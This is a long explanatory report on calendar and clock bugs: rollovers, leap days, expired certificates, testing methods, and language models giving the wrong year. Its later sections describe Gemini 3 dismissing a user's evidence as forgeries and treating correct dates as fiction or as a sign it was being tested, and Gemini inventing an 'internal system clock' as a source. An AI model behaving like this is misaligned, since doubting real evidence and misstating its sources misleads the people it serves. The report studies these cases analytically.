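The 2019 GPS rollover came at 23:59:42 UTC on 6 April, because GPS time is 18 seconds ahead of UTC. It was 7:59 pm in New York, where the city's wireless network failed that evening and stayed down for about ten days. The network carried data from police number-plate readers and let engineers control traffic lights remotely. Some Boeing 777s and 787s showed dates in August 1999, which delayed flights. The US government had published a warning a year earlier.

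Many receivers got through the April 2019 rollover by using a form of windowing. Their software contains a base date, often its release date, and assumes that the current date is within the following 1,024 weeks. A receiver with a base date of 1 January 2012 gives correct dates until August 2031 and then goes back to 2012. Receivers can therefore fail on dates that aren't in any public calendar of rollovers. In October 2021, for example, a bug in gpsd, a program that many computers use to read GPS receivers, could set the date back to March 2002. Newer GPS signals have a 13-bit week number, which rolls over about every 157 years, but only receivers that use it benefit.

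### The Zune, 31 December 2008

On 31 December 2008, day 366 of a leap year, the 30-gigabyte 2006 model of Microsoft's Zune music player stopped working. Microsoft blamed the model's clock driver in its *Advisory* (2008). *Debugging the Zune Blackout*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, reproduces the driver's code.

The driver counted days from 1 January 1980, which was day 1. To find the current year, it started at 1980 and repeated these steps:

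1. If 365 days or fewer remain, stop.
2. If the year is an ordinary one, subtract 365 days and go on to the next year.
3. If it is a leap year and more than 366 days remain, subtract 366 and go on to the next year.

The steps leave out a leap year with exactly 366 days remaining.

| Year reached | Days remaining on 31 December 2008 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 10,593 | Subtract 366 |
| 1981 | 10,227 | Subtract 365 |
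| … | … | … |
| 2007 | 731 | Subtract 365 |
| 2008 | 366 | No change, so the loop never ends |

Princeton CITP's post starts from a day count of 10,592, which is one too low for 31 December 2008. The years 1980 to 2007 contain 28 × 365 + 7 = 10,227 days, and adding the 366 days of 2008 gives 10,593. Starting from 10,592, the loop would have reached 2008 with 365 days left and stopped normally, as it did on 30 December.

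On 1 January 2009 the loop reached 2008 with 367 days, subtracted 366 and correctly arrived at day 1 of 2009. Microsoft therefore told owners to let the battery run flat and restart the player after noon GMT, when it was 1 January everywhere. Changing the test from "more than 366" to "366 or more" would have ended the loop but produced day 0 of 2009.

Testing the code on every date from 1980 to 2040 would have caught the bug. This would have taken about 22,000 runs, which is trivial for a computer. A reader commented on the post that the same source file also contained an almost identical version of the calculation without the bug.

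### Windows Azure, 29 February 2012

The Zune bug stopped each player separately, but at Windows Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform, a leap day bug in one small program led the recovery system to take working servers out of service. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012) describes the sequence.

Azure runs customers' programs on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server. When a virtual machine starts for the first time, a "guest agent" inside it creates a certificate, so that the server can send it passwords and keys in encrypted form. The certificate lasts one year. To find the end date, the guest agent added one to the year and left the month and day alone, so on 29 February 2012 it got 29 February 2013, a date that does not exist. The failure then spread:

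1. The guest agent could not create the certificate, so it shut down without contacting the server.
2. The server waited 25 minutes, restarted the virtual machine and tried again. After three failures, or 75 minutes, it reported that its own hardware was faulty.
3. The controller, which manages a cluster of about 1,000 servers, took that server out of service and moved its virtual machines to others.
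4. On the new servers, each virtual machine needed a new certificate, and its guest agent failed in the same way.

The third step caused most of the damage, because one new virtual machine could take a server out of service even though the older ones on it were working. If, for example, each server held eight virtual machines and the controller moved each of them to a different server after a failure, one server would drop out after 75 minutes, 8 more after 150, 64 more after 225 and 512 more after 300. Azure limited the damage by halting automatic recovery in a cluster once too many servers had reported faults.

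The bug took effect at midnight UTC, and the first clusters reached that limit 75 minutes later, at 01:15. They failed so quickly because Microsoft was installing new software on them at the time, which created many new certificates. Developers found the bug at 02:38. At 02:55 Microsoft stopped customers everywhere from starting or changing applications, which it had never done before. By 13:23 most clusters had the fix and customers could manage their applications again.

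Seven clusters had a second outage, caused by a faulty fix rather than a calendar rule. They were partway through the software update, so Microsoft simultaneously sent all their servers an older version with a corrected guest agent. The package contained an incompatible network component, which disconnected every virtual machine in the seven clusters at 10:47, including the healthy ones. Engineers had tested the package on one server but had not checked whether its virtual machines could reach the network. Most of the seven clusters were working again by 16:00, but Microsoft did not report all services healthy until 10:15 the next day.

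The leap day bug therefore explains only part of the 34 hours. A hurried repair and a recovery system that treated a software fault as a hardware failure also prolonged the outage. This is Microsoft's own account, but much of it is embarrassing to the company, and the reported times are consistent with how the bug worked.

### New Zealand fuel pumps, 29 February 2024

Twelve years later, self-service fuel pumps across New Zealand stopped accepting payment on leap day. Reuters' *'Leap year glitch' shuts some New Zealand fuel pumps* (2024) reports failures at Allied Fuel, Gull, Z Energy and BP, all of which used Invenco's payment software. Invenco's John Scott said in RNZ's *Finding issue behind petrol station leap day glitch took some 'head scratching'* (2024) that the system was down for about 14 hours and came back at around 7 pm. The company supplied about 1,200 sites, 80 to 90% of the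 country's stations. Drivers could still pay inside at stations that had a shop.

The same system had worked for 15 years, including three earlier leap days. Scott said a recent upgrade had introduced the fault. A good record on past leap days therefore offers little protection once the code changes. Nobody outside Invenco can say whether the mistake resembled Azure's without seeing the code.

On leap day 2024, four Japanese prefectures also failed to issue driving licences. Ewell (2024), in *NZ Leap Day Self Pay Petrol Pump Failures*, quotes Paul Eggert's message to the time zone database's mailing list, which noted that the trouble began at about 20:15 local time. That does not obviously fit a bug that starts at midnight. An overnight job or a calculation on dates entered that day might have caused the failure, or it might have had nothing to do with the leap day.

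### Expired certificates

A certificate is a signed file that links a cryptographic key to its owner and gives the dates between which programs should accept it. An expiry failure happens when nobody replaces the certificate before its chosen end date and programs then reject it, as they are meant to.

Logitech's *macOS Certificate Issues ITDM Support FAQs* (2026) explains an outage that began on 7 January 2026 and affected Options+ and G HUB, the two apps customers use to adjust Logitech mice and keyboards. Each app's components check one another before they communicate, confirming who signed each component and that the signing certificate is still valid. When the certificate for Macs expired, the components failed this check although nothing in them had changed. The apps showed a purple screen or a spinning logo, and customers lost their custom settings, but basic mouse and keyboard functions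 kept working.

PC Gamer's *An expired certificate led to the Logitech app going down* (2026) gives the expiry date as 6 January, five years and a day after the last renewal. A difference in time zones could explain the extra day. According to Cult of Mac, some users got Options+ working again by setting their Mac's date back to 5 January. This is good evidence that the expired certificate caused the failure, because only the date changed.

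The expired certificate also disabled the apps' updater, so customers had to download the fix manually. A signature can include a trusted timestamp, which proves that the developer signed while the certificate was valid. Checking that timestamp would have avoided the outage. For apps that developers distribute outside its store, Apple keeps accepting such signatures after the certificate expires.

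In March 2025, second-generation Chromecasts and Chromecast Audios, Google devices that play video and music from the internet, stopped working in many countries. Cyber Security News (2025) traces the failure to an expired certificate, valid from 12 March 2015 to 9 March 2025, that the devices needed to prove they were genuine. Google advised owners not to reset the devices because a reset could make recovery harder. CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices, but there's a catch* (2025) credits users and independent researchers with finding the expired certificate. Their diagnosis is convincing because the certificate's end date, which anyone can read, matches the day of the failure.

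An expired certificate caused an earlier outage at Azure's storage service in February 2013. Microsoft's *Windows Azure Service Disruption from Expired Certificate* reports that encrypted (HTTPS) traffic failed worldwide while unencrypted (HTTP) traffic to the same service continued. A fault in the storage itself would have stopped both.

The evidence for an expired certificate is weaker in the case of a large Microsoft outage that began on 31 August 2026. Customers could not send or receive email through Exchange Online, and other services such as Teams also had trouble. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) blamed a forgotten certificate renewal, based on one reader's error message that named an expired certificate. Inside IT's *Weltweite Störung bei Microsoft-Diensten* (2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation, which was a problem with a core authentication configuration that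 several internal services used. Suped's *Microsoft 365 outage disrupts Exchange Online mail flow* (2026), an account from an email security company, notes that Microsoft's public status summary does not name an expired certificate as the cause. Suped's account puts full recovery at 10:00 UTC on 3 September, 67 hours after the start.

Both explanations could be true, since an authentication configuration can contain certificates. But the message shows only that one component encountered an expired certificate during the outage. The expired certificate could have caused the outage, or the faulty configuration could have pointed to an old certificate that Microsoft had already replaced.

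Browser makers and certificate issuers have agreed to cut the maximum lifetime of public website certificates from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. More frequent renewals create more chances to miss one, but they also make manual renewal impractical. An automatic process that runs every few weeks will probably fail less often than a manual one that somebody last carried out five years ago. The new limits do not apply to certificates like Logitech's or the Chromecast's.

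### Known dates and simultaneous failures

In that reply to the mailing list, Ewell remarked that the leap day failures refuted "the tiresome argument" that unpredictability was the problem with leap seconds. The operators in 2012 and 2024 knew that 29 February was coming but not that their code would fail on it, and months of normal use could not have revealed the fault. The Zune had been on sale for two years before its first 31 December in a leap year, and Logitech's certificate had worked for five years before it expired.

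Knowing the date makes testing easier, since engineers can set a test machine's clock forward and see what breaks. This would have exposed the Zune, Azure and Logitech faults, but probably not the one in Exchange, because the number that crashed the engine came from Microsoft's update service. To catch that fault, engineers would have had to test an update numbered for 2022.

Spare machines offer little protection against these failures. Suppose two servers each fail on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both fail together on about one day in a million. But if both run the same code and it cannot handle 29 February, both fail that day, and moving work from one to the other doesn't help. Operators can avoid this with certificates by staggering the expiry dates across machines, so that the first failure is small and alerts them to the rest. For leap days and rollovers,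 they can run a few test machines with clocks and incoming data set a week or two ahead.

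## Surveys of date and time bugs, and tests that catch them

Most date bugs never cause an outage. Someone reports a wrong time on a screen, and a developer changes a few lines. In *It's About Time*, Tiwari, Chen, Joukov and colleagues (2025) studied 151 such everyday bugs and their fixes from open-source Python projects on GitHub. They describe it as the first systematic study of date and time bugs in real software.

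### The Python study

Tiwari and colleagues classified each bug by the date or time concept involved, the operation the program was performing and the root cause. Mistakes with time zones were the largest group. In more than half of the bugs, the program constructed a date or time value incorrectly. The root cause was often a misconception about a library, such as its defaults or its behavior in edge cases. Most of the bugs were inside a single function, and simple changes to a few lines fixed them.

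Ganssle (2019), in *Stop using utcnow and utcfromtimestamp*, describes a trap that fits all of these findings. Python's utcnow function returns the current time in UTC but doesn't label it as UTC. Python 3 treats an unlabelled time as local time when it has to convert it. Suppose a program runs on a laptop in New York at 16:00 UTC on 1 July 2026:

1. The program calls utcnow and gets 16:00, with no time zone.
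2. It asks Python to convert that time for a user in Berlin.
3. Python takes 16:00 to be New York time, which is 22:00 in Berlin. The right answer is 18:00.

On a server whose local time is UTC, the same code gives the right answer, so it can pass every test there. In Python 2, the second step raised an error. A one-line fix gets the current time with the UTC label attached. Python's developers have since deprecated utcnow.

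Programmers also get defaults wrong because reasonable libraries have different ones. Microsoft (2016) compares several ways of adding a year to a leap day. Starting from 29 February 2028, they give these results:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding one to the year field in Windows C++ code | 29 February 2029, which does not exist, so a later conversion fails |
| The same step in standard C++ | 1 March 2029 |
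| The same step in JavaScript | 1 March 2029 |
| The AddYears function in Microsoft's .NET | 28 February 2029 |

The first row is essentially the mistake that brought down Azure in 2012. Someone who moves from JavaScript to .NET could easily expect 1 March and get 28 February.

### Common bugs and costly bugs

The Python sample includes only bugs that somebody noticed and a developer fixed in public. It therefore shows which mistakes are common among repaired bugs in one language, but not how often programs go wrong in use. It also leaves out the C code in devices such as the Zune.

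Time zone mistakes dominate the survey but rarely appear in the incident reports, where leap seconds, leap days, rollovers and expired certificates cause most of the damage. This is probably because a time zone bug tends to affect users in some places on ordinary days, so one of them complains and a developer fixes it. A leap day bug stays hidden for years and then affects every copy of the program within a day. Expired certificates may not appear in a survey of code because the usual fix is to replace the certificate, not change the code.

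Both kinds of evidence show that the repairs are small, as at Cloudflare, but the size of a repair is a poor guide to how much harm the failure caused.

Both kinds of evidence probably undercount errors that produce a plausible wrong answer. A contributor to *Why is datetime.utcnow deprecated?*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, subtracted 22:00 on 25 March 2023 from 07:00 the next morning, both labelled as Paris time. Python gave nine hours, but only eight had passed because the clocks went forward that night. Python ignores clock changes when it subtracts two times with the same time zone object. A payroll program with this bug would overpay the night shift by an hour once a year, and few employees would complain. *DateSAT* (Cui, Tiwari and Padhye, 2026) cites a more serious case, in which a bug at the US patent office appears to have given more than 27,000 patents legally inaccurate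 expiry dates. A researcher discovered the bug, which had caused no outage.

### The life cycle of a leap year bug

Matt Johnson-Pint spent part of his working time at Microsoft looking for leap year bugs before the leap day of 2020. His post *On the Life Cycle of a Leap Year Bug* contrasts them with ordinary bugs, which usually last days, weeks or perhaps months after release, until a user runs into them and complains and the developer fixes them.

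A leap year bug gets through testing unless somebody tests with the right date. The program then works for years, and so do the programs of other teams that copy its code or build on it. Meanwhile, the original developer may change jobs. On 29 February, Johnson-Pint writes, several services can fail at once, and nobody can find anyone who knows why. Alternatively, nothing crashes but the month's figures are off by a day. The faulty code may also happen not to run that day, in which case the bug survives for another four years and the code seems even more reliable.

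It is not unusual for a bug to go unnoticed for years. *KNighter* (2025), a project that used a language model to write bug-finding tools, found 92 previously unknown bugs in the Linux kernel that had been there for 4.3 years on average. Those bugs could have surfaced on any day, and on different machines at different times. A leap year bug affects all its users at about the same time, so developers can't rely on the first complaint to warn them before other users are affected.

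Some leap year bugs last much longer than a day. A sales report might define the past year as the 365 days before today. On 1 December 2024, that period would have started on 2 December 2023, so the report would have left out a day's sales. The same error would have occurred every day from 1 March 2024 to 28 February 2025. Programs can also fail on 31 December, the 366th day of a leap year, if they reserve only 365 places for daily data. In C, the extra value can overwrite whatever is next in memory, which is also a security risk.

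### Simulated clocks

A program is hard to test on 29 February if it always asks the operating system for the date. The usual solution is to pass the clock in as a parameter. This invented Python function works out when a one-year certificate should end:

```python
def certificate_end(clock):
    today = clock.today()
    return today.replace(year=today.year + 1)
```

In normal use, the caller supplies a clock that reads the real date. A test supplies a fake clock that always returns 29 February 2028, and Python raises an error because 29 February 2029 does not exist. The test takes a fraction of a second and works on any day of the year. Microsoft recommends this design, with a rule that application code should never read the system clock directly.

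The fake clock controls only the code that uses it, so if the function calls a library that reads the real clock, the library still gets today's date. Somebody also has to think of testing 29 February. A fake clock that always returns the same time would not have exposed Cloudflare's bug, which occurred only when the second of two readings was earlier than the first. Programmers can write a fake clock that runs backwards, but only if they have considered that a clock might do so.

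### Moving the system clock forward

Engineers can instead change the date on a whole test machine, which also affects libraries and programs they did not write. Microsoft advises against this in most cases. Kerberos, a widely used login protocol, by default rejects a machine whose clock is more than five minutes off, and certificates may appear to have expired. The machine then fails for reasons unrelated to the leap day, or never reaches the faulty code. Engineers can avoid this by building an isolated copy of the system whose login servers use the same false date, but that takes much more work.

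A test with the clock moved forward can also create false confidence. Nobody will notice that a yearly total is missing a day unless they check the total. Even a bug that causes a crash shows up only if the test runs the faulty code. At Azure, for example, a test that started no new virtual machines would have missed the certificate bug.

Microsoft's advice still seems too strong for simple devices such as the Zune, which had no login server to get in the way.

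### Generating boundary dates

Both methods depend on choosing the right dates. Obvious candidates are 28 and 29 February, 1 March, the days around New Year, the ends of months, clock changes and rollovers. The time of day matters too, because 29 February in UTC begins at 4 pm on 28 February in California.

Random dates are a poor substitute. Cui and colleagues had ChatGPT write two Python functions to check whether an event falls within 18 months of a starting date. One counts whole months between the dates, and the other adds 18 months to the start. They compared the functions on 10,000 random pairs of dates using Hypothesis, a tool that generates test inputs, and found no difference. But the functions disagree for a start of 31 March 2025 and an event on 30 September 2026:

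- The first function counts 18 months from March to September, then subtracts one because the 30th comes before the 31st. That leaves 17, so the event is inside the window.
- The second function looks for 31 September, which does not exist, and rounds down to 30 September. The event is not before that date, so it is outside the window.

Only about seven starting dates a year cause a disagreement, and each does so with exactly one event date. If both dates were picked uniformly at random from a ten-year span, fewer than one pair in 200,000 would show the difference, so a test of 10,000 pairs would usually miss it. Testing the last day of each month as the start, with the three days around the end of each window as events, would find it within 36 pairs.

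DateSAT, Cui and colleagues' tool, finds such dates by solving equations and inequalities about the calendar instead of trying one date after another. It found a disagreement in 0.023 seconds, while CrossHair, a more general tool that analysed the Python code directly, found none in 300 seconds. But DateSAT needed the two functions rewritten as about a dozen comparisons, and a mistake in the rewriting could hide a bug. It also can't show which function is right, because that depends on what the contract or law means by "18 months".

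Time zones have boundary cases as well. Elastic, which makes the search software Elasticsearch, had a test that chose time zones at random. When it picked Antarctica/Macquarie, the test failed only on machines with a 2020 update to the time zone database, because those machines treated the zone as having daylight saving time. The failure exposed a real bug that occurred whenever local time moved back.

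Ireland is another useful test case, because its law treats summer time as standard and winter time as the exception. Doubrovkine (2026) describes a Ruby library that detected a clock change between two times by checking whether each was in daylight saving time. With the time zone set to Dublin, Ruby's check could return different results for the same instant, depending on how the program had constructed the time value. The library then corrected for a clock change that had not happened and described a one-minute gap as "less than 1 second". The fix compares the two times' offsets from UTC.

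### Static checks

Static checks examine code without running it, so they don't need a test date. Tiwari and colleagues think such checks could catch common kinds of high-impact date bugs, which is plausible because many are short mistakes inside one function. In 2016, Microsoft knew of no static checking tool for leap year bugs.

Some code analysis tools now check for specific date and time mistakes. A search for "datetime" among the 414 rules in SonarSource's *Python static code analysis* returns seven, including one against utcnow. SonarSource's *Write Clean Code with Python Date & Time Libraries* lists another rule, against passing a pytz time zone straight to Python's datetime constructor. For New York, that can produce a time four hours and 56 minutes behind UTC, an offset based on the city's nineteenth-century solar time.

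Python's *datetime* documentation mentions DateType, an add-on that gives times with and without a zone different types, so a type checker can reject code that confuses them. DateType would not catch the Paris error, because both of those times had a zone. Bovenberg wrote a new date library after concluding that the existing alternatives did not fix most of Python's pitfalls.

Other mistakes depend on what the programmer meant. Adding 365 days is correct for a 365-day loan and wrong for an anniversary, though the code may look identical. A rule that flagged every such addition would produce so many false alarms that programmers would probably switch it off. For the Exchange fault, a strict rule could at most have flagged the storage of a date-based number in 32 bits.

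### Date bugs in code written by language models

Nobody seems to have published a study of date bugs in code written by language models. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that bugs in such code often resemble common human ones, because the models learned from human code that contained mistakes. If so, time zone mistakes should also be common in model-written code, but this is an inference. The newest GPT model in the studies it reviewed was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the survey's findings may not describe current models well. The two ChatGPT functions show that model-written date code can contain a subtle inconsistency, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

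Tests written by language models can also contain calendar mistakes. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), an AI agent looked for bugs in Python libraries by writing and testing properties that should always hold. For dateutil, a popular date library, it wrongly assumed that Easter always falls in March or April, and it filed a bug report because the library gave 5 May as the date of Orthodox Easter in 2480.

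The library was right. Orthodox churches calculate Easter with the Julian calendar, which gives 19 April for 2480. The Julian calendar will then be 16 days behind the Gregorian, so the Gregorian date will be 5 May. The agent's proposed repair would make the function raise an error for any Easter outside March and April, including the Orthodox Easter of 5 May 2024.

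## Observations of deployed models that got the year wrong

In May 2025, the language model on Google's search page was still giving the year as 2024.

Four faults can make a model give the wrong year. The model may receive no date and rely on its training, receive the date but override it, copy the year from an old web page, or start from the right year and get the arithmetic wrong. A screenshot rarely shows which one occurred, though the wording sometimes gives a clue.

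### "Is it 2025?"

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes from web pages and that appear above the ordinary search results. Android Authority's *Don't Google "Is it 2025?" unless you want to laugh* (2025), published on 28 May, reports that a Reddit user searched "Is it 2025?" and got an answer with the right day and month but the wrong year, 2024. The site's reporter tried the query and also got the wrong year. "What year is it?" triggered no overview, and Google correctly displayed "2025".

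Other people got different answers. Search Engine Land's *Is it Tuesday?* (2025) collected several on 29 May, a Thursday. One overview stated both that it was not 2025 and that it was. Another cited "a calendar" and gave the date as 28 May 2024. For "Is it Tuesday?", Google answered that it was Wednesday, 29 May. One version of that answer linked to Google's home page as a source, but the page did not give the day.

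The system may have given the wrong weekday because it took the year to be 2024, when 29 May fell on a Wednesday, or it may have been off by one day.

Laptop Mag's *Google's AI push overshadowed by an awkward date error* (2025) describes tests by Wired in which one Google AI overview answered that it was 2024, but 2025 in parts of New Zealand and Russia. That was true for a few hours on 31 December 2024, so the overview was probably repeating something written for that day, either from a web page the search had retrieved or from the model's training data.

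The error may also predate the Reddit post. BGR's *Google Spent Billions Building AI Just To Make Search Dumber Than Ever* (2025) describes the same wrong answer and treats Google co-founder Sergey Brin's call for 60-hour weeks, which became public in late February, as recent news.

Google spokesperson Meghann Farnsworth told Wired that the company was working on an update. Futurism's *What Year Is It?* (2025) points out that the statement, which TechCrunch also received, did not explain the error. By 30 May, AI Overview was giving the right year, although the source it cited kept changing, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI Overview now correctly answers it's 2025* (2025).

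The repair was incomplete. In *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes*, Schwartz (2025) usually got the answer "Yes, according to the provided information, the current year is 2025", despite having provided no information. About a tenth of the time the answer was still 2024, and once it was "No, it is not 2025. The current year is 2025." Schwartz suspected a manual fix. The phrase about provided information resembles Qwen3's reply through OpenRouter, and it would make sense if Google had started adding the date to the model's input. If so, the model made the remaining errors by disregarding the date it was given, but only Google could confirm this.

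### "Is 2027 next year?"

Google's AI Overviews got the year wrong again in January 2026. Firstpost's *'2026 is next year'* (2026) reported that a user on X had posted an overview that read "No, 2027 is not next year. 2026 is next year". On 7 January, Storyboard18's *Google AI Overview wrongly states 2026 is next year, Elon Musk reponds* (2026) found that Google seemed to have switched off the overview for that exact question, but adding "AI Overview" to the query brought back an answer that gave the current year as 2025. AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, ran on the newer Gemini 3 and answered correctly.

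The arithmetic in that screenshot is correct, since 2026 does follow 2025. About a week later, Landymore (2026) got a different error from the same product, reported in *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*. This overview had the current year right but miscounted, calling 2027 "two years away from the current year (2026)" and putting 2028 before 2027. Another attempt gave the current year as "2025 (as of early 2026)", which suggests that the right date was in the input and the model overrode it.

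Landymore also asked the free version of ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether next year would be 2027. Both replies began with "No", followed by a correction. Claude's correction gave the right date, Thursday, 15 January 2026, and concluded from it that next year would be 2027.

In both replies, the "No" came before any visible working. It could come from the training data, because the right answer to the question was no in text written before 2026. Or the models may tend to answer "no" to such an obvious question, whatever the year. Setting the date in the prompt to 2025 and asking whether 2026 is next year would help to distinguish these explanations, since older text then favours "yes".

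### Conversations without a date

The best evidence for a missing date comes from a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025). On 3 April 2025, a user was debugging a script with Gemini 2.5. In its reasoning, the model described the 2025 dates in the script's output as "far in the future" and attributed them to an error in the computer's clock. When the user gave the actual date, the model replied that it was 3 April 2024 according to its "internal system clock".

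Gemini has no internal clock. It seems to have taken the day and month from the user and the year from its training, and then made up a source. Models can also be wrong about where their answers came from.

Another contributor to the thread found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in the web app but gave May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Someone replied that the app comes with search and other tools, while AI Studio has none unless the user turns them on. This suggests fairly strongly that the model was not given the date in AI Studio. However, one user was sure that AI Studio had given the correct date a few days earlier, so Google may have changed something.

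When a model has the year wrong, people can waste time looking for a date fault on their own machines. One contributor described asking for help with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing logins, and repeatedly being told that the machine's date was wrong.

In the best-known case, Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. Karpathy wrote that the model would not accept that the year was 2025. When he gave it articles, images and Google Image results as proof, it called them fakes and pointed to small details in the thumbnails as signs of AI generation. Karpathy then noticed that the Google Search tool was off. With the tool on, the model looked up current pages and accepted the date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*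 (2025) adds that it apologised.

Karpathy guessed that this was an earlier version of the model with a stale system prompt. If so, the prompt may have contained an old date, which is a different fault from containing no date. The public account does not include the prompt.

The model's initial mistake about the year is not surprising, since Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives the model's training cutoff as January 2025, about ten months before the test. Its response to the evidence was odd, because a whole series of forgeries is a far-fetched explanation when the alternative is that some months have passed since training. It did make some sense to trust the search tool more than the user's articles, since a user can forge an article more easily than a search result.

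### The present as fiction or as a test

After the release, some users who read Gemini 3's reasoning found doubts about the date even when the prompt supplied one. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked the model to edit some text. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, the model called this an "implied future date" and decided to treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". The reply contained the edits Blair had asked for and showed no sign of these doubts. Another user reported similar doubts in a substantial fraction of sessions in the code editor Cursor, sometimes about search results as well.

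The pattern was still present three months later, in February 2026, when a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model answered correctly, but its reasoning treated news pages from 2026 as "alternate reality or satire". On another question, the prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, and the reasoning took this as further evidence that the conversation was a test. The user found that the final answers were nearly always reasonable, but that the model used a lot of time and tokens to reach them.

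These are the clearest cases of a model overriding a date it had received. Google warns in its prompting guide that Gemini 3 "may revert to its training data" when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by stating that crabs are fictional. A true date later than anything in the training data could have a similar effect.

Developers can add an instruction to follow the supplied date. Tabbit, a Chinese-language site with prompting advice, reproduces one for Gemini 3.5 Flash that ends "Remember it is 2026 this year." An earlier copy of the same line has 2025. A developer who leaves the line unchanged will give the model the wrong year from the following January.

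The transcripts show that Gemini 3 produced this kind of reasoning for several people, on ordinary tasks, with the right date in the prompt. They don't show how often this happened, because people tend to post strange transcripts rather than dull ones. Google displays a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, so the wording may not be the model's own. Blair's edits might have been the same if the reasoning had used the correct date, and it would take an experiment to find out whether the mistaken belief affected the output. Whether the model internally represents the year as 2024 is a separate question.

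The model's own estimates don't help much. When Blair asked it how likely a casual coding task was to be an evaluation, its answers ranged from 10% to 65%. Blair suspects that Google trained the model on too many evaluations. Somebody else suggested that the behaviour was a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents. The transcripts are consistent with both explanations and don't favour either.

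### The best guess without a clock

A model without a date can still make a sensible guess. Suppose its developer releases it nine months after the training cutoff and people then use it evenly for eighteen months. Questions arrive between 9 and 27 months after the cutoff, and the average delay is

$$9 + \tfrac{18}{2} = 18 \text{ months}.$$

A model that always takes its cutoff as the present is therefore 18 months out on average. Guessing 18 months after the cutoff reduces the average error to 4.5 months. If the model has to name a year, the best choice depends on when in the year its training data stopped:

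| Training cutoff | Period of use | Questions in 2025 | Questions in 2026 | Questions in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of January 2025 | November 2025 to April 2027 | 11% | 67% | 22% |
| End of June 2025 | April 2026 to September 2027 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| End of September 2025 | July 2026 to December 2027 | 0% | 33% | 67% |

The cutoff year is a poor guess in every row, and in two of them it is never right.

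The gap between a model's cutoff and its release varies a lot. Gemini 3 Pro's was close to the example's nine months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a cutoff of January 2026 and a release on 9 June 2026. *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026 and a release on 1 September 2026, only about two months later. If Anthropic withdraws Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2027, the earliest date it allows for, and use is even until then, two thirds of the questions will still arrive in 2027, the calendar year after the cutoff.

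Use of Fable 5.1 probably won't be even over time, though, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and many customers will have switched. That makes 2026 a better guess for Fable 5.1 than the simple calculation implies. Other models continue to get some use for a long time. Claude Opus 3 had training data up to August 2023, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and Anthropic kept it available to developers until January 2026, more than two years later.

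The model also has to work out its own cutoff, which is difficult. Ai2 (2025), a research institute, reports from work on its open Olmo models that a stated cutoff often does not match what a model knows about a given topic, partly because even a recent copy of the web contains many old pages. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several partial cutoffs in some models, possibly from different stages of training. A model that estimates its cutoff from where its knowledge thins out will tend to place it too early, so it should add some months to correct for that too.

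The best answer to "what year is it?" is then something like "probably 2026, but I can't check", and the model should be ready to accept correction. The same reasoning counts against treating a late date as a sign of fiction. In the example, every genuine question arrives at least nine months after the cutoff. A model with Gemini 3's cutoff should therefore expect to see a prompt dated November 2025.

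### What a screenshot leaves out

People share wrong answers because they are funny. Willison (2024) writes in *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search* that he had heard that AI companies talk internally about "screenshot attacks", bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing screenshot. If ten million people ask a question and one answer in 100,000 is wrong, there are a hundred wrong answers to post, and on social media these can look the same as a bug that affects everybody.

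The May 2025 error was clearly not that rare, since reporters at several outlets reproduced it. Schwartz's figure of "around a tenth", from after the fix, is the closest available to an error rate, but the article doesn't give the number of attempts. If it were two wrong answers in 20, for example, that would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

An analysis by the start-up Oumi for The New York Times found that about 90% of sampled AI Overviews were accurate, according to *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). That figure covers questions in general, so it doesn't show how often AI Overviews get the year wrong.

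A screenshot also doesn't show the settings, or sometimes even which model was running. In a viral clip from September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode miscounted the letters in "seventeen" and named GPT-6 as its underlying model. An OpenAI employee replied that it was an older model, GPT-Live-1 (Landymore, 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*). The missing details matter even more for date errors. Karpathy's case depended on whether search was on and what the system prompt contained, and a screenshot of the conversation would have shown neither.

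Companies can also change a product before anyone investigates. Switching off the overview for one wording of the 2027 question removed the evidence but did not necessarily fix the fault. On 27 January 2026 Google made Gemini 3 the default model for AI Overviews (PPC Land, 2026), so anyone who repeated the query in February was testing a different model. The Claude result is also hard to check now, because requests to Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own platforms fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 30 November 2026 as the model's retirement date there.

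## Tests of date arithmetic, calendars and elapsed time

Ability tests give a model a fixed set of questions with known answers and count the correct replies. They measure how often the model makes mistakes such as counting two years from 2026 to 2027, an error that appeared in one Google overview.

### Adding and comparing dates

A typical easy question gives an appointment on 6 May 2026 and asks for the date 30 days later, which is 5 June. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models 70 questions each of about this difficulty. Four models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5, got 69 or 70 right. The fifth, Qwen3-VL-Plus, got 57. It always recognised that an appointment was no longer upcoming, but it classified a date as past in only 1 of 14 cases, so the wording probably caused the errors.

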